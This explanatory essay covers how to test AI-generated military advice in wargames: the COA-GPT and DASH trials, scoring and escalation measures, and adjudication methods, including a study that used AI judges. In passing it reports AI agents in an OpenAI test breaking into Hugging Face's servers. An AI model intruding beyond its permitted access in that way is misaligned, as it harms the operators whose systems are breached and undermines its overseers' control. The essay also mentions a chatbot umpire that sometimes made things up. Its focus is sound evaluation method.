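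*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) tested its plans in simulated combat. The US Army Research Laboratory study had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo plan an armoured attack across a river in the video game StarCraft II, with units altered to resemble tanks and infantry. A plan gained ten points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost ten for each unit lost or pulled back across a bridge. Without human help, the language model's plans outscored earlier AI systems on average. However, the enemy was the game's built-in program, which defended fixed positions. The 50 runs for each version of the system were also five plans played ten times each. Since the game is mostly deterministic, those runs are much closer to five independent observations than to 50.

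Reports on trials in 2026 cover speed more than quality. The Air Force ran a larger event called MASH in May. Host (2026), in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*, quotes its director on faster decisions, but the data were still being analyzed. The Army took COA-GPT to a big field experiment in California in July, but the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) reports no results from it.

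At a training centre in Louisiana in April, the 3rd Mobile Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used AI to analyse orders and draft documents but declined to let it write plans. Its commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, told reporters that language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space", according to Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026). Three of his staff officers, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, gave a different reason, which was that the commander should decide where to concentrate force and how much risk to accept. They did catch the software inventing names for boundaries on the map and getting travel times wrong by 30 to 60 minutes. But the brigade never asked it for a course of action, so it has an informed opinion about AI plans and no test of how good they are.

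### A frozen plan or a live adviser

There are two obvious ways to bring the AI's advice into a game, and each mixes the quality of the advice with something else.

With a *frozen plan*, the AI writes its recommendation before the game and Blue's players carry it out. If Red does something the plan didn't foresee, the players must either keep following a plan that no longer makes sense or improvise, in which case the result partly reflects their own skill. The COA-GPT study illustrates the problem of following a fixed plan. The language model gave each unit one order to follow for the whole game, while the human expert steered units with a mouse and keyboard throughout. The best version of the AI system scored 3.4% below the expert and lost more units, which Goecks and Waytowich suggest may be due to the single order. The experiment can't show whether the expert had a better plan or just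 more chances to correct it. The best version had also received two instructions from a human, including one to send its aircraft against the enemy's.

A *live adviser* answers the players' questions during the game, and they may ignore its answers. The second DASH experiment worked roughly this way, comparing crews who had AI tools with crews who didn't. The result depends on uptake, meaning how often players follow the advice. If following it adds *v* points to Blue's score and players follow it in a share *p* of the runs, the average gap in score between teams with and without the adviser is about *p* × *v*. Advice worth 20 points that players follow 30% of the time produces a gap of 6 points, and so does advice worth 6 points that they always follow. This is a simplification, because players probably follow advice most readily when they would have done the same thing anyway.

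None of these accounts gives a value for *p*, and their evidence on uptake is anecdotal and mixed. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in the third DASH experiment, told DVIDS that she began as a sceptic but came to trust the tools, and described their plans as "about 80% solutions". The War Zone recalls a pilot in an earlier US military test who switched off an AI assistant because he was convinced it would endanger him. A press release is more likely to quote someone who came to trust the software than someone who stopped using it, so neither anecdote is much evidence of how a cabinet would treat advice on a quarantine.

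An evaluator can measure uptake by randomly assigning teams to play without an AI, with an AI adviser they may ignore, or with one that issues new orders every turn that they must follow. The difference in results between the first and third groups is the closest estimate of the advice's value, and the second group shows how much of that value remains when players can reject the advice. This design needs more runs, and players may carry out orders they think foolish half-heartedly. A partial remedy that needs fewer runs is to keep the frozen plan but require the AI to include branches, such as what to do if a freighter opens fire. In either case, the evaluator should log each piece of advice and what the players did with it.

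### Hiding the author and matching the effort

Players and adjudicators who know that an AI wrote a plan may trust it too much or too little. Hiding the author is easy with a frozen plan. An editor who takes no part in the game rewrites the quarantine and the blockade in the same format and at about the same length, and labels them A and B. This also removes polished wording that might sway an adjudicator. The person or AI that produced each plan should then check that the editor hasn't dropped anything. After the game, the evaluator asks the players which plan they think came from the AI. If they guess right much more often than half the time, the editing didn't hide the author.

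When players consult an adviser live, an answer that arrives in eight seconds reveals that an AI wrote it. For comparison, the evaluator could have human advisers reply through the same text channel and deliver every reply, human or AI, after the same few minutes. The players would then no longer experience the AI as fast, which is a loss if speed is part of what the sponsor is buying.

The comparator should also be prepared as carefully as the AI's plan. In the third DASH experiment, both sides received about 20 pages of briefing documents, but their conditions differed in other ways. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, described the differences in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The company behind the 97% tool had cleaned up the data and converted the written guidance beforehand.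 The humans faced problems outside their normal training, used unfamiliar stand-ins for their classified systems and worked under deliberate time pressure. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Part of the gap between 97% and 48% therefore reflects differences in preparation.

Matching the effort means giving both planners the same documents, preparation time, number of drafts, and rounds of criticism. The number of drafts is easy to overlook. If 70% of a tool's plans are workable, ten drafts contain about seven workable ones and three drafts contain about two. The extra drafts help a commander who can spot the bad plans. A commander who picks at random gets a workable plan 70% of the time with either number of drafts.

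Equal effort isn't always the right comparison. If a government in a real emergency would have either one minute of an AI's time or 19 minutes of a tired staff's, it may want to know which of those two plans to use, and a game with those unequal times is the relevant test. The result would not show whether the AI plans better than a rested staff with a week to work. The evaluator has to decide which question the game is for and include in the claim both the comparator and the time allowed to each author.

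## Defining and scoring success

The claim about the quarantine covers two results, weapons landed and deaths. Winning is a poor measure of strategic advice because good and bad plans can both win, although many sponsors would rather ask who won.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) ran a game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times. In *Wargaming a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan*, Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2023) judged each run by whether Taiwan remained autonomous. In most runs the assumptions favoured China but American forces still joined the fighting, and China didn't clearly win any of those. The United States lost 90 aircraft in one of these runs and 774 in another, a difference that a score based only on who won would miss. Cancian and colleagues attribute it mainly to American strategy. Some teams rushed aircraft to bases close to Taiwan and lost huge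 numbers of them, while others were more cautious. A leader might ask an AI system whether to send the aircraft forward, and knowing who won doesn't help to answer that question.

The team counted losses separately from the outcome because American and Taiwanese policy sets autonomy as the goal and doesn't mention losses. *The First Battle of the Next War*, Cancian and Heginbotham's summary of the same study, concludes that "Victory is therefore not enough."

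### What to record

Some alternatives to "who won" are simple counts. Others need coders, people who read the record of a run and sort what happened into categories.

| Measure | In the quarantine game | Who records it | How far two coders should agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives reached | Weapons landed by day 60 | Control, from the adjudicator's rulings | Almost completely on a count, less on a label such as "stalemate" |
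| Losses | Deaths, ships sunk, trade lost | Control, from the same rulings | Almost completely |
| Escalation | The most violent step each side takes | Coders who don't know which plan Blue was following | Well, if each step is a visible act |
| Options left open | Ships and missiles remaining, and whether Red can still back down | Control counts the stocks, coders judge the rest | Well on stocks, poorly on political room for manoeuvre |
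| Reasons | Why Red's captain stopped or sailed on | Players, on the turn sheet; coders then group the answers | Poorly at first, because one answer can fit several groups |

The last column gives expectations, not measurements, and the evaluator should check them by having two people code the same runs separately. The percentage on which they agree can mislead. Suppose each coder marks 10 turns out of 100 as escalation. If they picked their turns at random, they would still agree on about 82 of the 100, because most turns are quiet (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Two coders who agree on 90 turns have found only five escalations in common. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been:

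(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, so 0.44 is a mediocre result despite the 90%.

In the invasion game, the project staff made the final judgement on each run, classing it as a Chinese victory, a Chinese defeat, or one of three kinds of stalemate (trending toward China, trending against it, or indeterminate). Judging a Chinese victory was mostly a matter of counting, since Chinese ground forces had to outnumber Taiwan's on the island. For a stalemate trending toward China, the Chinese had to hold more than three ports or airports, and their beachhead had to be in no danger of elimination. Two people could easily disagree about whether it was in danger. The published tally also contains an error. It lists 13 stalemates among the runs that favoured China, but the three kinds add up to 12. Publishing the results of each run would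 let readers catch such errors.

Coders can easily agree on losses, but the loss counts are only as accurate as the rules that produce them. Under the standard rules of the invasion game, about 6% of the slower cruise missiles fired at warships hit their target. Cancian and colleagues cite a historical count in which 34 out of 124 missiles, or 27%, hit ships that were on alert and defending themselves, so they played some runs with a hit rate of 25%.

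### Escalation scales

CSIS later ran a game in which China blockades Taiwan. Cancian (2025), in *Lights Out?*, describes two ladders of escalation, each with four rungs.

| Rung | China | Taiwan and the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coast guard and militia board merchant ships without opening fire | Taiwan uses force only in and near its own waters |
| 2 | Submarines and mines attack merchant ships | Taiwan attacks Chinese forces throughout the blockaded zone |
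| 3 | Open attacks on merchant ships and their escorts | American forces join the fighting inside the zone |
| 4 | Attacks on Taiwan itself, on American forces and perhaps on Japan | American attacks outside the zone, including on mainland China |

Each rung is a visible action by one side, which is easier to code than whether a crisis has become "serious". An evaluator could adapt the ladders for the quarantine game.

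In 21 of the 26 runs, the designers fixed each side's level of escalation in advance to see what losses the fighting would cause at each level, so those runs can't show whether a plan leads to escalation. In the other five, the players could escalate as they liked, and two of those runs ended with American missiles hitting mainland China and Chinese missiles hitting Guam and Japan. To find out whether the quarantine is more likely than the blockade to cause a war, the evaluator would also have to let the players choose how far to escalate.

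An escalation ladder ranks actions but doesn't measure the distance between them. If one plan reaches rungs 1 and 4 in its two runs and another reaches rungs 2 and 3, both average 2.5, but only the first led to general war, at rung 4. Reporting the highest rung reached in each run, and which side climbed first, is better than averaging.

Other scales give each act a number. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had three language models, since superseded, play governments in 90 simulated crises. He recorded how often they chose civilian targets and gave their strikes a value for expected civilian casualties. Meta's LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per crisis, compared with 0.90 for Google's Gemini-2.5. These numbers can be meaningfully averaged, but the designer has to decide what each act is worth, and Drinkall doesn't claim there is a correct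 answer for the models to match.

### Adding the scores up

A plan may do well on one measure and badly on another, so evaluators often use a weighted decision matrix to reach a verdict. They score each plan on each criterion, multiply each score by a weight for the criterion's importance, and add up the results.

An evaluator might compare two plans for defending a border province. Plan A counterattacks at once, and plan B gives ground and waits for reinforcements. Scores run from 0 to 10 and higher is better, so a 3 for losses means heavy losses.

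| | Territory | Losses | Escalation | Total with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 8 | 3 | 4 | **6.2** | 5.3 |
| Plan B | 5 | 7 | 6 | 5.6 | **5.9** |

With the first set of weights, plan A's total is 0.6 × 8 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 6.2. Plan A scores higher with these weights and plan B with the second set, although the games went the same way.

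Anyone who sets the scoring weights after seeing the scores can choose the winner, and some people usually want to. In *Your boss, players and sponsor*, Downes-Martin (2012) warns that the game director's superiors, the senior players and the sponsor frequently try to influence a game's design, even during play. The dispute over Millennium Challenge, a large American military exercise in 2002, was partly about what counted as success. The sponsor should agree to the weights in writing before the first run.

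After the last run, the evaluator should vary the weights to see where the ranking changes. If losses and escalation always share the remaining weight equally, the two plans tie when territory has a weight of 0.5. Plan A is then the better choice only for a government that cares more about territory than about losses and escalation together. A minister can more easily judge whether that describes the government than interpret scores of 6.2 and 5.6.

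The evaluator also has to fix the scales in advance. Suppose 70 people die under plan A and 30 under plan B. On a scale where 0 means 100 deaths and 10 means none, the plans score 3 and 7, as in the table. If 0 means 1,000 deaths instead, they score 9.3 and 9.7, and plan A now wins by 7.2 to 6.7 under the second set of weights. The weights are the same, but the longer scale has cut the influence of losses to a tenth.

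The blockade game avoided the problem by not naming winners or losers. Cancian reports military losses, the cargo that got through and the effect on Taiwan's economy and society, and leaves readers to weigh them. This is more honest than reporting a single total that depends on hidden weights. But readers will then choose their weights after seeing the results, so a sponsor choosing between two plans should still write the weights down before seeing the results.

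### Averages and worst cases

A plan that usually does better may occasionally end in catastrophe. Suppose the blockade scores 80 out of 100 in 19 runs out of 20 and ends in nuclear war in the other, while the quarantine scores 70 every time. If nuclear war scores 0, the blockade has the higher average, 76. The quarantine would have the higher average only if nuclear war scored below −120, which is impossible on a scale that stops at 0. The designer who chose that scale therefore ensured that the blockade would rank higher, perhaps without noticing.

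One way to score plans is to set a limit before play, such as rejecting any plan that leads to nuclear use in more than a stated share of its runs, and then compare averages only among the remaining plans. Judging each plan only by its worst run is simpler, but a single reckless player can make a good plan score badly. A plan with more runs also has more chances to go badly, so each plan needs the same number of runs.

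CSIS has also run a wargame of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 15 times with nuclear weapons available to the players. California Insider's *China, US Could Go to Nuclear War Over Chinese Invasion of Taiwan* lists five kinds of outcome, from a ceasefire in which the defeated Chinese forces withdrew to a general nuclear war with hundreds of millions of casualties. Even one general nuclear war would raise the average above ten million casualties per run and hide the differences among the other runs. The share of runs in which nuclear weapons were used is also not an estimate of the risk, because the game explored the conditions that might push commanders towards nuclear weapons and did not measure how likely they were to use them, according to the Taipei Times (2024).

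The main finding of *Confronting Armageddon* (Cancian, 2024) is that the pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when China's invasion was close to a defeat that might threaten Communist Party rule. A plan that does very well on territory may therefore raise the risk of nuclear use, the worst outcome. A weighted matrix does not show this link because it scores each criterion separately.

The rules of the earlier invasion game excluded nuclear weapons. Becca Wasser of the Center for a New American Security, who played in it, accepted that this kept the game manageable, but she told Insinna and Katz (2022), in *‘A bloody mess’ with ‘terrible loss of life’*, that it also meant neither side had to consider whether its conventional attacks might start a nuclear war. Advice to press a losing China as hard as possible could have scored very well under those rules.

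### Games that stop before the costs arrive

Most runs of the invasion game covered about three weeks, although Cancian and colleagues expected a real campaign to take months. In one run, Taiwan fought alone, and after three weeks China had taken two southern cities. The staff elsewhere called a similar position a stalemate trending toward China. They played the Taiwan-alone run to the end, and Chinese tanks reached the president's palace in Taipei in the tenth week.

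The team played the blockade game for 20 weeks, one week at a time. According to CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025), if no cargo arrived, Taiwan's electricity production would fall to 20% in the ninth week, when the coal ran out. That is enough only for emergency services, and a three-week game would have missed the drop. Stopping early can also make a plan look worse than it is. In a run where American and Taiwanese warships escorted convoys, electricity fell to 35% of its peacetime level before recovering by week 20.

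Control can make the turns longer once the pace slows, so that players reach month four without playing out every day. If the game has to stop early, the score should include what each side has left. In every run of the invasion game under its standard assumptions, the United States fired its whole stock of about 450 long-range anti-ship missiles within the first week. A team that holds its ground with no missiles left is worse off than one that holds the same ground with half its stock. Control shouldn't tell players which turn is the last, because they could use up everything on it.

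### Decisions or reasons

Stephen Downes-Martin, who studied wargames at the US Naval War College, thinks all of this measures the wrong thing. In his briefing *How An Opponent Wargames*, he argues that what matters is the beliefs, biases and habits of thought behind players' decisions, rather than the decisions themselves.

Downes-Martin's example is the game that Japanese naval officers played before the Battle of Midway in 1942. They dismissed the possibility that American carriers would appear on the flank of Admiral Nagumo's fleet, where they did appear. Downes-Martin argues that the game could not have shown what the Americans would do, but it could have exposed the belief that led the officers to dismiss that threat. The game's designers and analysts didn't challenge the belief because the officers who held it were too senior.

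Some findings come only from players' reasoning. The Arms Control Association's *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal* reports that in the 15 nuclear games, American nuclear superiority played no part in the Chinese teams' calculations about deterrence. This finding matters to anyone whose AI system recommends building more warheads, and counts of territory or losses would not have revealed it.

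Taken strictly, Downes-Martin's view makes it impossible to compare plans. If decisions in a game don't matter, neither do their results, such as which weapons landed, so the evaluator has a list of beliefs but no way to rank the plans. Green's role-plays suggest that decisions in games carry some information.

The players' reasons are still the best check on a ranking, because they can reveal errors that favour one plan. Suppose the quarantine wins because Red's players told their freighters to stop. If they wrote that no insurer would cover a ship that crossed the quarantine line, the evaluator can ask insurers whether that is true. If they wrote that they were curious to see what Blue would do next, the quarantine won for a reason that wouldn't exist in a real crisis.

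Players may not know their own reasons, however. *Wargame players don't know that they don't know* (Downes-Martin, 2009) cites research showing that people are often unaware of what motivates them. Having players write down their reason on the turn sheet before the ruling at least stops them from inventing one to fit the result. The evaluator can also test a reason by changing the game. If Red's players say their freighters stopped because of insurance, control can have Red's government insure the ships in the next few runs. If the freighters still stop, insurance wasn't the reason.

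## Deciding the result of each move: rigid, free and matrix adjudication

A wargame's counts of weapons landed, ships sunk and deaths are totals of an adjudicator's rulings. On one turn of the quarantine game, Red's team orders a freighter carrying missiles to try to slip past Blue's two frigates at night, with its lights and position transmitter off. Somebody has to decide whether it gets through. Wargamers have four main methods for deciding, and the same orders can lead to a different result under each.

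### One freighter, four rulings

Suppose control rolls a 20-sided die for the freighter and gets a 12.

In *rigid adjudication*, fixed rules settle the result. The rulebook's table for night searches gives a ship a 60% chance of passing two frigates, so the freighter needs a 9 or higher on a 20-sided die. It rolls a 12 and lands its missiles. Blue's players object that they had a radar helicopter in the air, but the table has no entry for helicopters.

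In *semi-rigid adjudication*, the umpire starts from the same table but may adjust the result. Here, the umpire accepts the point about the helicopter, cuts the freighter's chance to 40% and writes down why. The freighter now needs a 13 and its roll falls short, so the frigates catch it.

In *free adjudication*, the umpire relies on professional judgement, sometimes without rolling dice. For example, a retired naval officer knows that only one of Red's ports has a crane strong enough to lift the missiles, so she expects the frigates to wait there and rules that they stop the freighter ten miles out. Another umpire, who has spent nights on a frigate's bridge looking for darkened ships, might rule that the freighter gets through.

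In a *matrix game*, Red's player argues that the night is moonless, the strait is full of fishing boats and the captain knows the coast. Blue's player answers that fishing boats have transmitters, so a ship without one stands out. A referee then assigns a probability and rolls the die, a procedure that *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* (Turnitsa, 2016) credits to the game designer Chris Engle. Other versions let the group set the odds. If five people put the freighter's chance at 30%, 40%, 40%, 50% and 90%, a roll of 12 fails if the group uses the median (the middle estimate), which is 40%, but gets the freighter through if it uses the average, which is 50%.

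A ruling can also be open or closed. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) takes these terms from the US Naval War College, where adjudicators make closed rulings on their own and open rulings with the players present. After a closed ruling, control can tell Red only that the freighter has stopped answering its radio. An open discussion would reveal the helicopter to Red, but it would also let Blue's players point out that the umpire had forgotten it.

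### From tables to judgement

By the 1870s, many umpires had replaced the tables and dice of the Reisswitz game with their own judgement because the rules were too slow, according to Epstein. Armies have used both approaches ever since. Free Kriegsspiel removed the arithmetic but made the game depend on the umpire. War Room, the online journal of the US Army War College, repeats a complaint from the period that nobody available knew how to run it properly. Rigid adjudication survives in software. OpAnalytics, a wargaming website, compares today's combat simulations to rigid Kriegsspiel, except that the players see a screen instead of the rules.

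| Method | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid | The same move always gets the same odds, and players can check them | No answer for moves the rules leave out; a wrong number is wrong in every run |
| Semi-rigid | Keeps a common starting point but allows for the helicopter | Slower, and the adjustments can favour one plan |
| Free | Can handle any move, and can explain a failure as well as count the losses | Depends on who the umpire is, and perhaps on the day |
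| Matrix | Everyone hears the reasons; works on subjects without data | Awkward with many players, and good talkers gain |

The Naval War College has used several of these methods. Its Halsey Alfa programme, in which students repeatedly play out a war in the Pacific, uses semi-rigid rules. Craig Koerner of the college described them at a 2022 forum, which Burns, Berbrick and colleagues (2022) summarise in *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches*. The programme bases its tables on exercises, weapons tests and intelligence. Both teams can consult the tables, and the adjudicators assess every shot. Koerner finds it relatively easy to judge the results of firing, but much harder to judge whether an overloaded headquarters would overlook a vulnerable ship.

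For the college's biggest games, Pete Pellegrino's adjudicators relied on experts. In Global 14B, one of these games, players submitted an average of 683 orders per move. With two moves a day, adjudicators have about two hours for each, and sorting the orders can take a third of that. Pellegrino told the forum that experts also follow rules, but the rules come from their own experience, which differs from person to person and may not cover the case. He doubts that anyone can really tell him how to repel 20 bombers from a ship. The players are experts too, and when a ruling surprises them, they often conclude that the adjudicators don't know their job. Navy Warfare Development Command, by contrast, runs a game by email and takes two weeks to adjudicate each move.

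Turnitsa describes deterministic rules, which use no dice and always give the expected result. If a gun fires 100 rounds and each has a 25% chance of hitting, the rules award 25 hits. Removing luck can make two plans easier to compare, but it can also hide the rare event that matters most. Suppose each boarding of a freighter in a quarantine has a 5% chance of killing someone. The expected toll of ten boardings is half a death, and a rule that works with averages may never produce a death in the game. With dice, at least one boarding turns deadly in about 40% of runs, and some of those crises may escalate. The deterministic rule would therefore make the quarantine look safer than it is.

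Umpires also have to decide what an order means. Reid Pauly, a political scientist at Brown University, told the same forum about a Cold War game in which the Soviet team used nuclear weapons. The team had filed the strike earlier as a contingency and never got the chance to confirm it. One participant thought control should have asked the team to confirm it, because drafting such an order is much easier than giving it. The same problem arises when an AI system's plan includes branches such as "if a freighter opens fire, sink it". Before the first run, control needs to decide whether Blue's players must confirm a branch.

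### Settling a matrix argument

Tom Mouat, who wrote a practical guide to matrix games, describes five ways to settle an argument between players, ranging from an umpire's decision to a method he calls estimative probability. Epstein reports that Mouat usually uses estimative probability in professional games and recommends it for analytical games and high-level policy. It works like this:

1. The players argue for and against the action.
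2. Each participant privately chooses a card showing the chance of success, from 10% to 90%.
3. Everyone reveals their cards at once.
4. In a group of fewer than about 20, the median sets the odds, which keeps one extreme estimate from dragging the result.
5. Someone records how far apart the estimates were.

Revealing the cards at the same time keeps players from following an admiral who speaks first. Mouat records the spread of estimates because disagreement is a finding in an analytical game. In the freighter example, the person who said 90% may know something about searching for ships at night that the others don't.

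Mouat also describes methods without dice, in which participants vote on whether an action succeeds and may answer "not sure". He treats the number of unsure votes as a sign of how important and divisive the result is. Jeff Appleget, who taught wargaming at the Naval Postgraduate School, lists a similar range of methods: consensus, an umpire, voting, and weighted or average probabilities.

Jeremy Sepinsky, a wargame designer at the research organisation CNA, thinks debate suits small groups and subjects for which nobody knows what numbers to put in a model. He told the forum that better combat models add little to a game's accuracy, because the biggest error is that players can't predict their own future decisions. That may be true of a game's overall story, but a small error in a detection table can still distort a comparison of two plans if it affects only one of them.

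Matrix voting is also a problem as a test because the voters have a stake in the result. If Blue has four players and Red has two, Blue's players will usually determine the median. An evaluator could give each side the same number of votes, or take the estimates from experts who aren't on either side.

### Epstein's replay of 378 actions

Most of this advice comes from practitioners' experience. Epstein, a Monash University researcher who also founded a wargaming consultancy, looked for a study that compared the methods with everything else held fixed. He found none, then ran one with AI systems as the umpires.

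The moves came from an exercise published by Epstein's consultancy, the Long Game Project. It was about an incident in July 2026, when AI agents in an OpenAI test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Seven roles, including the lab, the investigators and a regulator, act over six turns of one month each. A fixed script supplied every action. He used nine games of 42 actions each, for a total of 378.

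Each action came with the player's estimate of its chance of success and a list of arguments for and against. The exercise's rulebook converts the estimate into a number to reach on a 20-sided die, so 60% becomes 9. It then adjusts the roll by up to three points, depending on whether the arguments for outnumber those against, and adds any bonus or penalty for resources. This rigid rule is unusual because the player's own estimate sets the odds, whereas a traditional table uses outside data.

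Epstein kept the original die rolls and got new rulings in three other ways. In the semi-rigid version, an AI judge started from the rulebook's number and could adjust the ruling within limits, giving a reason. In the free version, the judge had the same information but set the number itself. The fourth method used a panel of four AI judges from different companies, each working alone, and took the median of their odds, as Mouat advises. Since the die roll stayed the same, any change in a result came from the adjudicator. For example, one player claimed a 60% chance and rolled a 10. Under the rulebook, a bonus of 2 brought the total to 12, which beat the required 9. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, judging freely, required a 12 and added no bonus, so the action failed.

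Epstein then had Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 judge all the actions again. This gave him each judge's noise floor, the share of its rulings that change when it judges the same moves again. The table shows how many results changed.

| What changed | Semi-rigid | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, except that Opus 5 judged again | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Nothing, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro judged again | 6.1% | 13.5% |
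| Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Opus 5 | 7.7% | 17.5% |

Replacing a free umpire can change more than one result in six, but the old umpire would have changed nearly as many if it had judged the same moves again. Two judges that differed only by chance would disagree about as often as the average of their noise floors, the rates at which each judge disagrees with itself. That average is 4.4% under semi-rigid rules and 14.7% under free judgement. This leaves about 3 percentage points under either method that could be due to the change of judge, and Epstein says nine games can't confirm a gap that small.

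Epstein expected judges with a starting number to vary less, so the finding is the size of the reduction. The judges weren't simply copying the rulebook, since Opus varied less than Gemini even though it kept the rulebook's required number in only 16% of its semi-rigid rulings, compared with 93% for Gemini.

### Why a steady pass rate hides the changes

The rulebook and the panel gave different results for 40 of the 378 actions. The panel turned 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. Most of these changes cancelled out, so the success rate rose only from 72% (271 actions) under the rulebook to 74% (279) under the panel. An evaluator who checked only that rate would conclude that the two adjudicators agreed.

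Epstein's exercise didn't compare two plans, but his totals show how such a comparison could go wrong. Suppose half the actions had been for the quarantine and half for the blockade, with 135 and 136 successes under the rulebook. If all 24 new successes had been for the quarantine and all 16 new failures for the blockade, the score would have become 159 to 120, while the overall pass rate would have moved by only two points. This is the worst case, and random changes would affect both plans about equally. But the evaluator has to count the changes for each plan separately to see whether they favored one.

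Epstein also checked whether the exercise's four published findings held when the adjudicator changed. One finding, that the players adopt a condition on releasing future AI agents, was based on 190 rulings. It held in all nine games in every adjudicator's first run, and in eight games in one repeat run. Another, that the next generation of agents takes up its predecessors' work, was based on 15 rulings. It held in six games under the rulebook and in six to nine under the AI adjudicators, and the count changed in every repeat run.

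He recommends counting the rulings behind each conclusion. The count is useful and easy to make, but it also matters how close those rulings were. A third finding rested on only 11 rulings and never moved by more than one game. In the quarantine game, the claim about deaths might depend on one ruling about a scuffle on deck. An evaluator should examine that ruling closely before arguing about the other two hundred.

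The panel's warning signs didn't work. Its result was no more likely to differ from the rulebook's when the four judges' estimates were far apart, though Epstein had expected it to be (the correlation was 0.02). The judges could also say they were unsure, but none did in 1,511 rulings. Mouat designed these signals for people, who may be better at admitting doubt, so the failure is evidence about these AI judges and not about his method with human players.

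Epstein also learned to combine the judges' overall odds rather than the separate parts of those odds. On one action, the four judges required rolls of 14, 11, 17 and 12 and added bonuses of 3, 3, 9 and 6. With the bonuses included, the chances of success were 50%, 65%, 65% and 75%, which are closer together than the required rolls alone make them look. Taking the median of the rolls and the median of the bonuses separately can produce a ruling that none of the judges would have given.

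The experiment doesn't measure which rulings were right, so a semi-rigid judge could be consistent but wrong more often than a free judge that changes its mind. Epstein plans to have two human wargamers judge 40 of the actions without seeing the AI rulings, but hasn't done so yet. He used one scenario, and many actions recurred with the same wording across the games. The repeat runs came six weeks after the first, so the AI services may have changed in between. The judges also saw less of the game than a human umpire would. The paper is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, and Epstein's consultancy could profit from its conclusions. Claude, the model family that includes Opus 5, wrote the analysis scripts.

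The scripted players also limit the results, because nobody reacted when a ruling changed. In a live game, a freighter that gets through on the second turn changes what both sides do on the third, so a single changed ruling could change the rest of the game. Epstein kept the moves fixed so that he could trace any change to the adjudicator. His percentages therefore describe individual rulings and don't show how often a different umpire would reverse the result of a game.

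### A simulation in Global 21

A simulation can give a rigid ruling on moves that are too complicated for a results table. The US Naval War College tried this in Global 21, the largest wargame in the college's history, with more than 700 participants over nine 20-hour days. *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, by Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, describes how software called Virtual Wizard helped decide whether each side could detect, locate and track some of the ships at sea.

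The simulation required details that fleet commanders don't decide, such as each ship's exact course, speed and formation. So a few players on each side, called the Battle Watch, monitored the simulation minute by minute and made those choices within the commanders' orders. Analysts then had to separate the Battle Watch's decisions from those of the commanders and their staffs. This would seriously complicate a test of AI advice, because a skilled Battle Watch could make a bad plan succeed or a good one fail.

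The software also needed powerful computers, secure networks, more space, and people who could both run the model and tell whether its output made military sense. Compton and colleagues think the software made detection more realistic, but they don't compare its rulings with what experts would have decided. They recommend simulation only where the game's questions depend on results that human adjudicators can't credibly produce, and where physics matters more than judgement. They warn that designers may shape the game around what the software can process.

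Some of the Navy's modellers are more confident in simulation. Philip Costello, an engineer who helped bring it into an earlier game at the college, told DVIDS that simulation gives "the hard data" on what will most likely happen, whereas experts would only debate it. Participants at the 2022 forum, however, agreed that adjudication should produce plausible results, not predictions. A good model could determine whether Blue's radar detects the freighter, but not whether the freighter's captain stops when a frigate signals, and the quarantine depends on both.

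The college also used AI tools to analyse the records of Global 21. The tools could summarise individual files but were unreliable at judging which events mattered, partly because adjudicators referred to the same ship by its hull number, an abbreviation or its name. Compton and colleagues recommend a single identifier for each unit and a time-stamped record that links every decision and its reason to the ruling. An evaluator needs the same record to judge the moves a second time.

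### Language models as umpires in the classroom

The Army War College has tried language models as assistant umpires in a teaching game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. According to War Room, earlier versions of the game, with strict rules and laborious adjudication, had mixed results. In the new version, instructors gave commercial chatbots both teams' written plans, the scenario book and each team's secret instructions, then asked the model to find where the plans conflicted and recommend an outcome.

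The model chose its own criteria for the recommendation: how each plan balanced risk against decisiveness, how well it combined different kinds of forces, and how it worked with allies. In large battles, the instructors decided who won and the model filled in the losses. In one failed landing in the south, it had the Chinese lose about 70% of two amphibious brigades. The model sometimes made things up, and the instructors corrected the report before the students saw it. They also adjusted some outcomes so that the students would have to deal with problems such as a disabled ship.

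The instructors judged the trial a success because students spent their time planning instead of learning rules. That is a good reason to use the method for teaching, but the college didn't test whether the model would recommend the same outcome twice. A model that rewards work with allies would tend to favour the quarantine, which needs other countries' cooperation, over a blockade that a navy can impose alone. An evaluator comparing the two options would have to set the criteria in advance and guard against plans written to sway the judge.

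### Choosing a method for two plans

To compare two plans, an evaluator should use the strictest method that covers the main moves of both equally well. Strict rules reduce noise, but equal coverage matters more. Suppose one plan is a blockade that relies on sinking ships, the other is a quarantine that relies on boarding them, and the rulebook has detailed tables for sinking but nothing on boarding. The blockade's results would then come mostly from the tables and the quarantine's mostly from an umpire's opinion. If the umpire was optimistic about boarding, the quarantine would win, and the evaluator would learn little about either plan.

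The choice also depends on the game's purpose. Philip Dupree of the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory told the 2022 forum that games meant to discover or explore ideas need only illustrative rulings, while games that compare alternatives need rulings precise enough to show a difference. Free adjudication is therefore fine for finding out how a quarantine might fail. Downes-Martin (2013), in *Adjudication*, cautions that common methods become unreliable on new problems with little data, partly because people treat the umpire as impartial when he is the game's dominant player.

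For the quarantine and the blockade, the evaluator could proceed like this:

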